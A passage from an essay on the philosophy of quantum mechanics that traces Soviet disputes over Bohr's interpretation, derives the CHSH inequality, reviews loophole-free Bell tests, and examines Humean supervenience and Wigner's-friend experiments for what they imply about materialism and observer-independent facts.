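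The president of the Academy of Sciences endorsed the article, and the first responses were mostly friendly. In April 1948 the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov attacked it in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, under a title that called it a philosophical centaur. Graham (1966), in *Quantum Mechanics and Dialectical Materialism*, notes that Maksimov accused Markov of saying that microscopic reality "does not exist" before measurement. Markov had said only that measurement prepares the state of a system. Letters to the newspaper pointed out this and other inaccuracies, but they did not protect Markov or the journal's editor, Bonifaty Kedrov, whom the authorities replaced. In 1951 a contributor to the same journal treated it as settled that complementarity was "an idealistic distortion of the foundations of quantum mechanics". Müller-Markus (1966), in *Niels Bohr in the darkness and light of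 soviet philosophy*, dates the heaviest attacks on Bohr's school to 1948–1954.

Maksimov's misquotation turned a claim about an electron's features into a claim about whether it exists. An electron can exist before a measurement without having an exact position, so Markov fully satisfied Lenin's definition. Maksimov needed the stronger claim because only that would have made Markov an idealist.

Ideology did far less harm to physics than to biology. In August 1948 the Party backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet geneticists lost their laboratories and posts. Physicists kept teaching quantum mechanics with small adjustments. In their 1948 textbook, Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz derived Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, did not mention complementarity, and explained measurement as an interaction between a quantum and a classical object, independent of any observer. Kojevnikov concludes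 that there was never a party line on how to interpret the theory, although officials pressed physicists to engage with Marxist philosophy.

*The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) links the physicists' resistance to their work on the atomic bomb. Korsakov similarly writes that, after the bomb project succeeded, the authorities decided to spare physics an ideological defeat. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, warns against exaggerating the role of ideology and traces much of the quarrel to jealousies among physicists that the war had made worse. Both explanations may be right, since physicists could make philosophical accusations out of personal grudges while the government protected the people it needed.

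### Blokhintsev's ensembles and Fock's possibilities

Dmitry Blokhintsev thought that changing Bohr's wording was not enough. In the 1949 edition of his textbook, he developed Nikolsky's idea into what physicists now call the ensemble interpretation. In this interpretation, the quantum state describes a large collection, or ensemble, of systems prepared in the same way. A magnet sorts an ensemble of silver atoms into two smaller ones, spin up and spin down, much as a prism sorts white light into colours. On this view, nothing mysterious has to happen to an atom's state when someone reads the result.

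The idea had a Marxist background in mathematics. Aleksandr Khinchin, who founded the Moscow school of probability theory, held that probability applies only to mass phenomena. In Kojevnikov's example, there is no mathematical probability that he will die tomorrow, but there is one that sixty people will die in a city like Vancouver. Such statistical laws leave open whether each individual event has a cause, and Soviet authors did not want to give up causality. Kojevnikov also suggests that they found it easier than German physicists to stop talking about individual particles, because their culture valued the collective more.

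Blokhintsev concluded that quantum mechanics satisfied Lenin's requirement that nature and its laws exist independently of any observer. But he did not say what a single atom does. If each atom already has a direction before it reaches the magnet, the quantum state leaves that direction out, and he needed a theory like Bohm's to describe it. If it has none, he still had to explain why each atom goes only one way. He left this question to future science. A materialist may do that, but it leaves the measurement problem unsolved.

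Fock disagreed sharply. He thought probabilities belong to single events, and that experimenters repeat an experiment only to check them. He suspected people who insisted on ensembles of hoping to find a deterministic mechanism underneath. To show that the quantum state of one electron could be objective, he adapted one of Bohr's examples, an electron that passes through a plate with two slits. If the plate is fixed, the electrons that arrive on a screen beyond it gradually build up an interference pattern. If the plate can move, no interference pattern forms, but experimenters can measure the kick an electron gives the plate, and an upward kick means the electron went through the upper slit.

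Fock imagined interrupting the experiment before anybody had decided which measurement to make. Physicists use the same wave function to calculate the probabilities for either measurement, so it cannot depend on which one they choose. He took it to describe what is possible for the electron in the given conditions. In his view, these possibilities are facts about the electron and its surroundings, and they don't depend on what an observer later does or knows.

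This answers the charge of idealism well, because it shows that one can take the quantum state to be complete, as Bohr did, without treating it as a description of somebody's mind. Like Blokhintsev's answer, though, it does not explain how a single result becomes actual.

In 1952 Maksimov edited a volume that condemned the Copenhagen philosophy and called for the rejection of relativity. Fock obtained a statement from the Academy that the book did not represent its official position, and he replied with an article, "Against the ignorant criticism of modern physical theories". *Voprosy Filosofii* printed Fock's article in early 1953, directly before a long article by Maksimov.

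Fock also thought that Bohr was partly to blame for the dispute. Bohr wrote that in certain circumstances physicists must give up causal description, and that instruments disturb atoms in an "uncontrollable" way. Fock held that physicists had to give up only Laplace's determinism, which is one kind of causality, and that no physical interaction is uncontrollable in principle. He told the Belgian physicist Léon Rosenfeld in 1956 that he and Bohr differed more in language than in content. He visited Copenhagen in early 1957 and reported that Bohr had denied being a positivist, someone who thinks that science should go no further than what we observe. In a 1958 article, Bohr criticised phrases such as "disturbance of the phenomena by observation". Fock translated the article into Russian, and in 1961 the Academy invited Bohr to the Soviet Union.

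Fock used Marxist language partly to protect physics, but the evidence suggests that he also meant it. In 1955 he told Tamm, who had objected to Fock's criticism of Einstein in the newspaper *Pravda*, that physicists could protect a theory from philosophers only by acknowledging its author's philosophical mistakes. But he had studied Marxism seriously in the early 1930s, and he risked a good deal for views that he could have kept to himself. Kojevnikov thinks it a mistake to dismiss such references to Marxism as forced or insincere.

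### Bohm and Rosenfeld

The argument also divided Marxists outside the Soviet Union. The American physicist David Bohm, who had briefly belonged to the Communist Party during the war, refused in 1949 to answer questions from the congressional committee investigating Communists. A court acquitted him of contempt of Congress in 1951, but Princeton University did not renew his contract, and he moved to Brazil. He was working there when his theory of particles guided by a wave appeared in 1952.

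Kojevnikov considers Lenin's account of the crisis in physics one of the inspirations for Bohm's theory, which Communist physicists in France, above all Jean-Pierre Vigier, enthusiastically adopted. Its deterministic laws and definite particle positions suited anyone who thought that Bohr had surrendered to idealism. But Louis de Broglie, who was not a Marxist, also returned in 1952 to a similar theory he had abandoned more than twenty years earlier. Politics may explain why some people wanted such a theory, but it doesn't affect whether the theory works.

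Bohm soon gave up determinism. In *Causality and Chance in Modern Physics* (1957) he suggested that nature has endless levels, each with laws that are only approximately true, and that chance and causal law both have a place at every level. This view is much closer to Lenin's claim that the electron is inexhaustible than to Laplace's determinism.

Rosenfeld was as committed a Marxist as Bohm, and he was Bohr's closest collaborator. His 1953 essay *Strife about Complementarity* defended Bohr against both Bohm and the Soviet critics. He thought complementarity was an excellent example of the Marxist principle that nature and thought develop through contradictions, because physicists need two descriptions that exclude each other. In his view, Marxists who demanded a return to determinism were falling back into the mechanism that Marx and Engels had rejected. Fock took the same side, and in 1958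 called the theory of de Broglie, Bohm and Vigier "simply absurd".

Rosenfeld's appeal to dialectics is weaker than Fock's argument about the two slits, because almost any pair of contrasting ideas can be presented as a dialectical contradiction. Mattick observed that Russian philosophers first denounced relativity and then celebrated it as dialectical. If Marxists can call both a theory and its opposite dialectical, the label does not help them choose between the two.

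### What the materialists disagreed about

All these people used the same Schrödinger equation and Born rule, and they all believed that electrons exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Nikolsky also required a materialist theory to describe events "objectively, in space and time", as independent of the observer. He treated independence from the observer and location in space and time as a single condition, but they are separate. Fock's possibilities are independent of the observer, although they are not events at definite places. Bohm's theory met both conditions. Nikolsky could therefore fairly have called Fock's picture of the world incomplete or hard to imagine, but not idealist.

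Heisenberg, the physicist whom Soviet writers accused most often of idealism, did not hold that measurement requires a mind. In *Physics and Philosophy* he replied to Blokhintsev and to the mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov, who wanted physicists to stop mentioning the observer and speak only of an electron's objective effects on other objects. Heisenberg answered that the observer only registers a result, which an apparatus can do as well as a person. He added that the quantum equations alone do not generally give a definite spot on a photographic plate, which is the measurement problem.

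Aleksandrov had no answer to this problem, because removing the word "observer" does not solve it. But Heisenberg also held that a measurement brings in the observer's incomplete knowledge, so the description is not completely objective. His critics had some reason to object to this, although he had still not said that the world depends on minds.

The disagreement outlasted Stalin and the campaign. *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (2020) describes how the Italian philosopher Silvano Tagliagambe went to Moscow in 1971 to study the philosophy of quantum mechanics. Two physicists supervised him. Yakov Terletsky thought the Copenhagen interpretation was idealist, while Fock thought complementarity was an expression of dialectical materialism. Tagliagambe sided with Fock.

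## Bell tests: what they rule out and what they leave standing

Bohr's Soviet critics wanted a theory of events that happen at definite places and do not depend on an observer, but they had no experiment that could test whether such a theory could be true. In 1964 John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, worked out what kind of experiment would be relevant. He admired Bohm's theory and had noticed its oddest feature, that distant particles affect each other directly. Bell asked whether another theory could make the same predictions without this direct influence. He proved that none can, given some assumptions that most people had never thought of as assumptions. Physicists have tested his result ever since, and people now cite their experiments as evidence that quantum mechanics has refuted realism, and materialism with it.

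### Why local causes give at most 2

Suppose a source sends one atom to Anna and its partner to Ben, whose laboratories are far apart. Each sets a magnet to one of two angles, chosen at random just before the atom arrives. They record +1 if the atom veers towards the marked end of the magnet and −1 if it veers away. They measure so soon after choosing that not even light could carry information about one's choice to the other's atom before it is measured.

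Afterwards they compare notes and multiply their two scores for each pair. The product is +1 if the scores agree and −1 if they differ. Write E(1,2) for the average product in the trials where Anna used her first angle and Ben his second. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, whose initials give the CHSH inequality its name, combined four such averages:

S = E(1,1) + E(1,2) + E(2,1) − E(2,2)

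Assume first that each atom carries whatever it needs to settle its score at either angle. Let A1 and A2 be the scores Anna's atom would give at her two angles, and B1 and B2 the scores Ben's would give at his. All four numbers are +1 or −1, and for any one pair

A1·B1 + A1·B2 + A2·B1 − A2·B2 = A1·(B1 + B2) + A2·(B1 − B2)

If B1 and B2 are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. The total for each pair is therefore +2 or −2, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

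This argument assumes that causes are local, so A1 and A2 do not depend on which angle Ben picks. It also assumes that the choice of angles has nothing to do with what the atoms carry. Anna and Ben never get all four numbers from one pair, so each average in S comes from a different batch of pairs, and the batches have to be alike. Doctors rely on the same assumption when they toss coins to decide which patients get a new drug.

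The sum also cannot exceed 2 if the atoms carry only chances. Let λ stand for everything relevant about a pair before the measurements. For pairs with the same λ, let a1 and a2 be Anna's average scores at her two angles, and b1 and b2 be Ben's at his. Each average lies between −1 and 1. If λ and Anna's own angle settle her chances, so that learning Ben's angle and score would not change them, the average product for each combination of angles is a1·b1, a1·b2 and so on. The sum becomes a1·(b1 + b2) + a2·(b1 − b2), which is at most |b1 + b2| + |b1 − b2|. That equals twice the larger of |b1| and |b2|, so it cannot exceed 2.

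Now put the atoms in the entangled state (up·down − down·up)/√2. If the magnets stand at an angle θ to each other, quantum theory predicts E = −cos θ, so the scores always differ when the magnets are parallel. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, use these directions:

| Anna's magnet | Ben's magnet | Angle between them | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
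| 0° | 135° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 90° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 90° | 135° | 45° | −0.707 |

S is then 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83. The exact value is 2√2, the largest that quantum theory allows. The scores agree in 85 per cent of trials for the first three combinations and differ in 85 per cent for the last. With local causes, the average rate of these results across the four combinations could not exceed 75 per cent.

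Anna cannot learn Ben's angle from her own scores, which are +1 half the time whatever he does. The pattern appears only when they compare their scores, so they cannot use the atoms to send a message faster than light.

### The experiments

Stuart Freedman and John Clauser reported the first violation of a Bell inequality in 1972. Alain Aspect and his colleagues in France followed with three tests in 1981 and 1982, which Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026) review in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*. Aspect used pairs of photons from calcium atoms, with polarisation in place of spin, and measured them at stations 12 to 13 metres apart. His second test gave S = 2.697 ± 0.015. But he set the angles by hand and left them fixed for long periods, so a signal carrying one station's setting could in principle have reached the other. In the third test he switched the light between two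 filters on each side, too fast for a signal to cross in time. The switching was regular, though, so the later settings could be predicted from an earlier one.

His detectors also missed many photons, so he could count only the pairs in which both were detected. If a photon tends to go undetected when its filter is at an unfavourable angle, the detected pairs could give an S above 2 even if all the causes were local. To exclude both this possibility and communication between the stations, physicists needed efficient measurements and a long distance between the stations in the same experiment, which nobody achieved until 2015.

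*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in Delft on single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. The equipment on each side selected a measurement angle and finished measuring within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to cover that distance. Each electron emitted a photon, the photons travelled by fibre to a station in between, and a particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons had become entangled. The team used this signal, not the success of the measurement, to decide which trials counted. After 220 hours they had 245 trials, with S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If only local causes were at work, the probability of a violation at least this large by chance (the p-value) was 0.039.

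Two experiments with photons followed within months. In Vienna, Giustina and Lita (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, used highly efficient superconducting detectors. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (2015) reports a similar test in Boulder, Colorado. Both teams used an inequality related to CHSH that tolerates more lost photons. A team in Munich entangled rubidium atoms in 2017 and reported a p-value of about three in a billion, but Gill and colleagues put the correct figure at 7 per cent.

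A later test in Zurich gave a much smaller p-value than any of the 2015 tests. In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) connected two circuits through a 30-metre aluminium tube cooled to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero. They ran more than a million trials in about 20 minutes and counted every one.

| Test | Entangled things | Distance | S | p-value |
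|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect, second test | photons | 12–13 m | 2.697 ± 0.015 | – |
| Delft, 2015 | electrons in diamond | 1,280 m | 2.42 ± 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | photons | 58 m | other inequality | 3.7 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | photons | 185 m | other inequality | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Zurich, 2023 | superconducting circuits | 30 m | 2.0747 ± 0.0033 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

The Zurich value of S is barely above 2 because the entanglement was imperfect, but with a million trials the margin of error is tiny. The Delft result would be weak evidence by itself, but together with the others it leaves no reasonable doubt that S exceeds 2.

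The remaining loophole concerns the choice of angles. In all the tests since 2015 mentioned here, random number generators made that choice. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers around the world supplied the choices for 13 Bell experiments on five continents. Those results also violated the inequalities. Someone could still suppose that the volunteers' choices and the particles had a common cause, and the Boulder team accepts that no experiment can be free of every loophole.

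### What one can give up

Since S exceeds 2, at least one assumption in the derivation is false. Most theories that solve the measurement problem while keeping definite results drop the assumption of local causes. Ordinary quantum theory also drops it if λ is just the quantum state. When the magnets are parallel, the state gives Anna's atom a one-half chance of scoring +1, but if Ben's atom has scored +1, hers is certain to score −1.

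Newton thought action at a distance absurd, and the connection between entangled particles looks like a new case of it. Unlike gravity, this connection does not weaken with distance, and it affects only the partner particle. A mechanist would prefer a hidden influence that travels from place to place at a finite speed, even if faster than light. Del Santo and Gisin explain how physicists can test such models against the rule that nobody can send messages faster than light. In arrangements with several observers, an influence with any finite speed would break that rule if quantum theory's predictions hold.

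A few physicists would rather drop the assumption that the settings are independent, a position called superdeterminism. On this view, whatever fixes the atoms' behaviour is also correlated with the random number generators, or with the choices of 100,000 volunteers. Gill replies that no scientific method could rule this out, and that we have to assume the opposite to do science at all. He seems right, since anyone who accepts such a correlation in Bell tests has to explain why it doesn't invalidate drug trials as well.

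Everett's followers deny that each measurement has a single result. If Anna's atom scores both +1 and −1, she has no single number to multiply by Ben's, and the average products describe how the two Annas match up with the two Bens when they meet. Many of Everett's followers conclude that nothing has to travel faster than light.

### Whether "realism" is on the list

Hensen and colleagues, like many physicists, say that the experiments contradict "local realism", a phrase that suggests one could keep locality by giving up realism. But "realism" has several meanings here. Hensen and colleagues use it to mean that physical properties are defined before observation and independently of it. Gill and colleagues use it to mean what they call counterfactual definiteness, the idea that a mathematical model can include the scores Anna and Ben would have got at the angles they did not choose. Philosophers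 usually mean that a world exists independently of our minds, which is the only one of these claims that a materialist asserts.

Del Santo and Gisin call "local realism" potentially misleading because it suggests that realism is a separate assumption. They derive the inequality from locality and free choice alone, and Storz and colleagues also list only two assumptions. The derivation with chances supports them, since it never mentions a score that Anna would have got. Bell's original 1964 argument did use definite scores, but he derived them rather than assuming them. With parallel magnets, Ben can predict Anna's result with certainty, so if nothing he does affects her atom, the result must already have been settled. The philosopher Tim Maudlin therefore holds that Bell simply proved that the world is non-local.

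Gill, Helland and Jongejan agree about the mathematics and the data, and wrote their paper together because they disagree about what follows. Inge Helland keeps locality and gives up realism. He argues that nobody who models the experiment can consider all four scores at once, so the scores have no joint probabilities. That is true, but it does not seem to save locality. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, where signalling is impossible, the four scores have joint probabilities if and only if a local model exists. Saying that they have none therefore restates the result of the experiments and does not explain why Anna's and Ben's scores match as they do.

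Gill thinks locality versus realism is a false choice, because the less a person takes to be real, the easier it is to call the rest local. He accepts that some events have no local mechanism. A QBist goes further and says that Ben's score is not a fact for Anna until she hears of it. This escapes Bell's argument by denying that results are the same for everyone, an assumption that the Local Friendliness theorem challenges more directly.

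### The case against materialism

The best-known claim that these experiments refute a mind-independent world is older than Aspect's work. *The Quantum Theory and Reality*, a 1979 Scientific American article by the French physicist Bernard d'Espagnat, states under its title that the doctrine of objects "whose existence is independent of human consciousness" conflicts with quantum mechanics and "with facts established by experiment". In the article, d'Espagnat derived a Bell inequality from three premises: that a reality independent of human observers causes the regularities we see, that inductive reasoning is valid, and that no influence travels faster than light. The experiments count against the three premises taken together, whereas the statement under the title rejects only the first.

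Consciousness also plays no part in the experiments. Machines choose the angles and record the scores within microseconds. An S above 2 is compatible with the Wigner-style view that the scores stay indefinite until somebody opens the data file, but it is no evidence for that view, because Bohm's theory predicts the same S with scores that are definite all along.

D'Espagnat believed in a "veiled reality", which exists independently of us but does not consist of separate objects acting locally. He gave a later paper, *Quantum Theory*, the subtitle *A Pointer To An Independent Reality*. According to Physics Today's review of his later book *On Physics and Philosophy*, he thought idealism too thin to take seriously.

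When Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger won the Nobel Prize in 2022, headlines described the universe as "not locally real". This means that the universe is not both local and real. It could still be entirely real, just as someone who is not a rich banker may still be a banker, but readers can easily take the phrase to mean "not real".

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They argue that today's AI systems are not conscious, partly on the ground that physicalism is false and matter is how a more fundamental, experiential reality appears to living things. They take physicalism's core belief to be that the physical world has definite properties whether or not anyone observes them. Citing Aspect, they say physicists had to give up either locality or realism. They add that a 2007 experiment also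 ruled out non-local realism, including Bohm's theory, leaving only anti-realism.

The last step is a mistake. Allori and Bricmont point out that de Broglie and Bohm's theory reproduces all of quantum mechanics' predictions, so no experiment that agrees with quantum mechanics can rule it out. The 2007 experiment tested an inequality that the physicist Anthony Leggett had derived for a narrower class of theories. In those theories, each photon leaves the source with a definite polarisation that fixes its average behaviour at its own filter, whereas Bohm's particles have definite positions.

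Bekkers and Ciaunica also ask too much of the physicalist, who can accept that an electron gets a definite spin only when it meets a magnet. In the same paper, they grant that physicalism and idealism both fit all the evidence and that no experiment could decide between them. If so, Aspect's experiments cannot count against physicalism.

### Two pairs with identical parts

Entanglement does threaten a different belief, that a whole is nothing more than its parts and the distances between them. Consider two joint states of a pair of atoms:

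singlet = (up·down − down·up)/√2

triplet = (up·down + down·up)/√2

There are two other triplet states, which do not matter here. In both states, each atom is found up half the time and down half the time at every angle of the magnet, so no measurement on one atom alone could show which state the pair is in. The atoms can also be the same distance apart in both.

Now turn both magnets on their sides. The state "up" equals (right + left)/√2 and "down" equals (right − left)/√2. Substituting these and multiplying out gives

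singlet = (left·right − right·left)/√2

triplet = (right·right − left·left)/√2

The atoms of the singlet always go opposite ways, and those of the triplet always go the same way. The pairs differ, although each atom in one has the same state as its counterpart in the other. A list of the state of every atom in the universe, and of every distance between them, would therefore leave out this difference.

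### Lewis's mosaic

David Lewis, who explained supervenience with a picture made of dots, also made the stronger claim that the world is at bottom only a vast mosaic of local facts. These facts concern qualities that "need nothing bigger than a point at which to be instantiated", and the only basic relations between the points are relations of space and time. Everything else supervenes on the mosaic, including the laws of nature, which for Lewis are the statements that summarise the whole mosaic with the best balance of simplicity and information. He called the thesis Humean supervenience, after David Hume, because it denies necessary connections between one part of the mosaic and another.

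Several philosophers have thought that entanglement refutes the view that everything supervenes on local facts. Paul Teller argued in 1986 that entangled things stand in relations that do not supervene on such facts. Tim Maudlin pressed the objection in *The Metaphysics Within Physics* (2007). If quantum states are part of what the world contains, he argued, a pair of atoms in the singlet state and a pair in a triplet state can match in every local fact about the atoms and still differ.

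Esfeld (2014), in *Quantum Humeanism*, replies that the quantum state need not be part of the mosaic. He starts from theories that put matter at definite places in ordinary space: de Broglie and Bohm's theory, and two versions of GRW, in which the world consists either of spread-out matter or of the hits themselves. In each theory, the wave function appears in the law for how the matter develops. Humeans already think that laws only summarize the mosaic, so they can treat the wave function as part of that summary. Other philosophers had made this move for Bohm's theory, and Esfeld extends it to the two versions of GRW.

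One objection is that two universes could begin with their particles in the same positions but with different wave functions, and then develop differently, so the positions do not fix the wave function. Esfeld answers that Humeans never claimed that the facts at one moment fix the laws. They claim that the positions of all the particles throughout history fix them, and if two wave functions fit the whole of history equally well, the difference between them corresponds to nothing physical. On this view, the two pairs of atoms differ as singlet and triplet because of where atoms go when they meet magnets. But some pairs never meet a sideways magnet, and a Humean has to say that such a pair is a singlet only because the best summary of everything else makes it one.

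Esfeld accepts two further drawbacks. First, Lewis's point-sized qualities play no role in quantum physics, so Esfeld discards them and keeps only points, some occupied by matter and some empty. Even mass and charge become terms in the summary of the mosaic. Second, nothing guides the matter. In Zurich the scores of the two circuits, averaged over more than a million trials, were more strongly correlated than local causes allow, and a Humean has to say that this is simply how the mosaic is. Bell thought that such correlations need an explanation. Esfeld replies that Humeans say the same about every law, and that the view of laws people draw from quantum mechanics is the one they already brought to it.

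Humeans have other options. Barry Loewer keeps Lewis's qualities by placing them at points of the wave function's own high-dimensional space, but he must then treat ordinary space as derivative. George Darby adds relations of entanglement to the mosaic. Esfeld objects that with these relations, an "up" in one place would require a "down" in a distant one, whereas Humeans want to recombine the parts of the mosaic freely.

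His reply shows that Humean supervenience can survive entanglement. But he goes too far when he concludes that physics by itself cannot refute a metaphysical view of this kind, because entanglement is his own reason for discarding the local qualities that Lewis put at the centre of the thesis.

### Whether a physicalist needs any of this

A physicalist does not have to be a Humean. She can count the joint state of two atoms as one more physical fact, whereas Lewis's thesis requires facts about single points to fix the physical facts themselves. If Maudlin is right, some of the basic physical facts she accepts are about pairs of objects, or about the whole universe. She can also agree with Maudlin, against Lewis, that laws govern what happens rather than merely summarise it.

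A materialist does not have to believe in locality. Causal closure puts no limit on the distance between a physical event and its physical cause. If Ben's magnet affects Anna's distant atom, one physical thing affects another. Materialists who accepted Newton's gravity would have little reason to object, since it also acts at a distance, but a seventeenth-century mechanist who believed that bodies act only by contact would have to reject this.

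In the introduction to the second volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1986), Lewis explained that he was defending Humean supervenience against philosophers' arguments, and that he would not grieve if physics showed it was false. He was not yet ready to draw that conclusion from quantum mechanics. He first wanted to see the theory without the stories in which an observing mind makes things jump. If it still implied non-locality after that, he was willing to accept it.

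## Wigner's friend and whether facts depend on the observer

Every Bell test assumes that a result recorded by one observer is a fact for everyone, though few people used to mention this. QBists deny the assumption, but no experiment bore on it until physicists put Wigner's friend, the observer in a closed laboratory, into a Bell test. If quantum theory applies to observers, either results are not the same for everyone or people's choices are correlated with events that they should not be able to affect. Del Santo and Gisin now include observer-independent facts among the things that Bell-type theorems constrain. A physicalist believes that the physical facts fix all the others, so if facts hold only relative to observers, she has to say which facts she means.

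Wigner asked whether his friend's observation collapses the quantum state. Even if it does not, one can still believe that the friend saw one definite result, which the quantum state does not specify. The newer arguments are about this belief.

### Frauchiger, Renner and Brukner

In 2018 Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner argued that observers who use quantum theory to reason about one another can reach a contradiction. In a version that starts with an entangled pair, two friends, Charlie and Debbie, sit in separate sealed laboratories and receive one atom each, in the state

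(down·down + up·down + down·up)/√3

Each friend measures whether the atom is up or down. Anna then tests the whole of Charlie's laboratory for a superposition, and Ben does the same with Debbie's. Their tests have two possible results, "plus" for the state (saw-down + saw-up)/√2 and "minus" for (saw-down − saw-up)/√2. Quantum theory gives four predictions:

- Charlie and Debbie never both see up, because the state has no up·up term.
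- If Anna gets minus, Debbie saw up. Had Debbie seen down, Charlie's laboratory would be in the plus state, and Anna could not get minus.
- If Ben gets minus, Charlie saw up, for the same reason.
- Anna and Ben both get minus in one trial in twelve.

In those trials, Charlie and Debbie must both have seen up, which never happens. Frauchiger and Renner concluded that at least one of three assumptions is false: that quantum theory applies to observers, that a measurement has a single result, or that one observer can adopt a conclusion that another has correctly reached with certainty.

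One can resist the conclusion by pointing out that Anna's test erases Charlie's record and Ben's test erases Debbie's, so nobody can ever compare all four results. Each prediction concerns two results that somebody could compare, but perhaps the predictions do not all hold at once. Mukherjee and Hance (2025), in *Limits of Absoluteness of Observed Events in Timelike Scenarios*, think that this kind of counterfactual reasoning weakens the conclusion. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, describes a stronger version of the argument with three entangled particles, in which the contradiction arises in every trial.

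Časlav Brukner derived a testable Bell inequality for two laboratories from free choice, locality and what he called observer-independent facts. The last assumption is that every measurement Anna might make on the laboratory has a true answer, whether or not she makes it. A six-photon experiment later violated the inequality. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that quantum theory conflicts with the existence of such answers even when there are no friends. *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems* (2022) recounts that critics therefore concluded that Brukner's theorem puts no limit on the objectivity of what the friends saw.

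### Three assumptions and a limit

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, removed this weakness by making assumptions only about results that somebody actually observes. Charlie and Debbie again measure an entangled pair in sealed laboratories. Anna and Ben then choose at random, far apart, what to do. Each can open the laboratory and ask the friend for the result, or undo the friend's measurement and measure the atom in another direction. Bong and colleagues assume three things, which they jointly call Local Friendliness:

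- **Absoluteness of observed events.** When Charlie observes a result, there is one result, and it is not relative to anyone or anything.
- **No superdeterminism.** Anna's and Ben's free choices are uncorrelated with what happened before they chose, including what their friends saw.
- **Locality.** Ben's choice does not change the chances of Anna's results, or hers the chances of his, even given what the friends saw.

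One friend is enough to derive a limit, so leave Debbie out and let Ben measure his atom directly. The atoms start in the state (up·down − down·up)/√2, and Charlie's magnet is at 0°. With the same directions as in an ordinary Bell test, quantum theory predicts:

| Anna | Ben's magnet | Trials in which their scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| asks Charlie and copies his score | 225° | 15% |
| asks Charlie and copies his score | 135° | 15% |
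| undoes his measurement, then measures at 90° | 225° | 15% |
| undoes his measurement, then measures at 90° | 135° | 85% |

The three assumptions make the last row impossible, given the other rows:

1. When Anna asks Charlie, her score is his. Charlie's score therefore differs from Ben's in 15 per cent of trials, at either of Ben's angles.
2. By absoluteness, Charlie also has a score in the trials in which Anna undoes his measurement. Her choice makes no difference to his score or to Ben's, so these two still differ in 15 per cent of trials.
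3. When Anna undoes the measurement and Ben uses 225°, her score differs from Ben's in 15 per cent of trials, and Ben's differs from Charlie's in 15 per cent. Hers can therefore differ from Charlie's in at most 30 per cent.
4. Ben's choice makes no difference to Anna's score or Charlie's, so the 30 per cent also holds when he uses 135°.
5. At 135°, Charlie's score differs from Ben's in 15 per cent of trials. Anna's can therefore differ from Ben's in at most 45 per cent.

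Quantum theory predicts 85 per cent because any change that follows the Schrödinger equation has an exact reverse. Charlie's measurement turns the starting state into

(up·sees-up·down − down·sees-down·up)/√2

where the last word in each term concerns Ben's atom. If Anna could control every particle in the laboratory, she could apply the reverse. Charlie would be back where he started, remembering nothing, and the atoms would be entangled as before, so Anna and Ben would simply be doing a Bell test. If Charlie's look had collapsed the state, the entanglement would be gone, Anna's score at 90° would match Ben's only half the time, and the limit would hold.

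This theorem is stronger than Bell's because its assumptions are weaker. Bell's limit also requires that, once we know the pair's history and the angles, learning Ben's score doesn't help us predict Anna's. Many physicists respond to Bell by dropping this requirement while still holding that nobody's choice affects anything far away. The five steps don't use the requirement, so dropping it doesn't help here, and physicists who keep locality and free choice have to give up absolute results.

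When Anna and Ben each have two options, the new limit is numerically the same as Bell's. When they each have three, it is looser, and scores can violate a Bell inequality without violating any of the 932 inequalities that define Local Friendliness.

### Photons and circuits as friends

Bong and colleagues tested their inequalities with pairs of photons. In each laboratory, a crystal sent the photon along one of two paths depending on its polarisation, and the path served as the friend. To read the friend's result, the experimenters inserted a mirror that revealed the path. To undo the friend's measurement, they left the mirror out, let the two paths recombine and measured the polarisation in another direction. They counted about 91,000 pairs for each of the nine combinations of settings.

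The experimenters also varied the state from a mixture (0) to full entanglement (1). At 0.80 and 0.81 the photons violated a Bell inequality but none of the 932 Local Friendliness inequalities. At 0.87 they violated a Local Friendliness inequality, and at the two highest values they violated one that is not a Bell inequality. Every result except the one at 0.81 was at least two standard deviations from the limit. The experiment left open the usual loopholes about distance, lost photons and the choice of settings.

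A more obvious objection is that a photon's path does not observe anything. Bong and colleagues agree that the path is not the sentient observer Wigner had in mind, and call their experiment a proof of principle. Someone who thinks that only people, or only large objects, observe results can accept all the data and keep all three assumptions.

Physicists have since tried to build more observer-like friends inside quantum computers. In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024) graded their friends by "branch factor", a statistical measure of how observer-like a system is. The photon's path scores 0, and they exceeded the Local Friendliness limit with friends that scored up to 16. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure, and list mass, complexity, irreversibility, consciousness and agency as alternatives.

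*Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti 2026) uses agent-like observers. The simplest friend records a result and flips a switch to match. Another uses one result to guess the next, and a third uses it to decide how much to bet. All of them exceeded the limit on an IBM quantum computer. But Laux and Cavalcanti worked out the betting policy and built it into the circuit, which calculates no probabilities. A thermostat also stores a reading and acts on it, so anyone who would not call a photon an observer will probably not accept these circuits as observers.

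### A friend that can think

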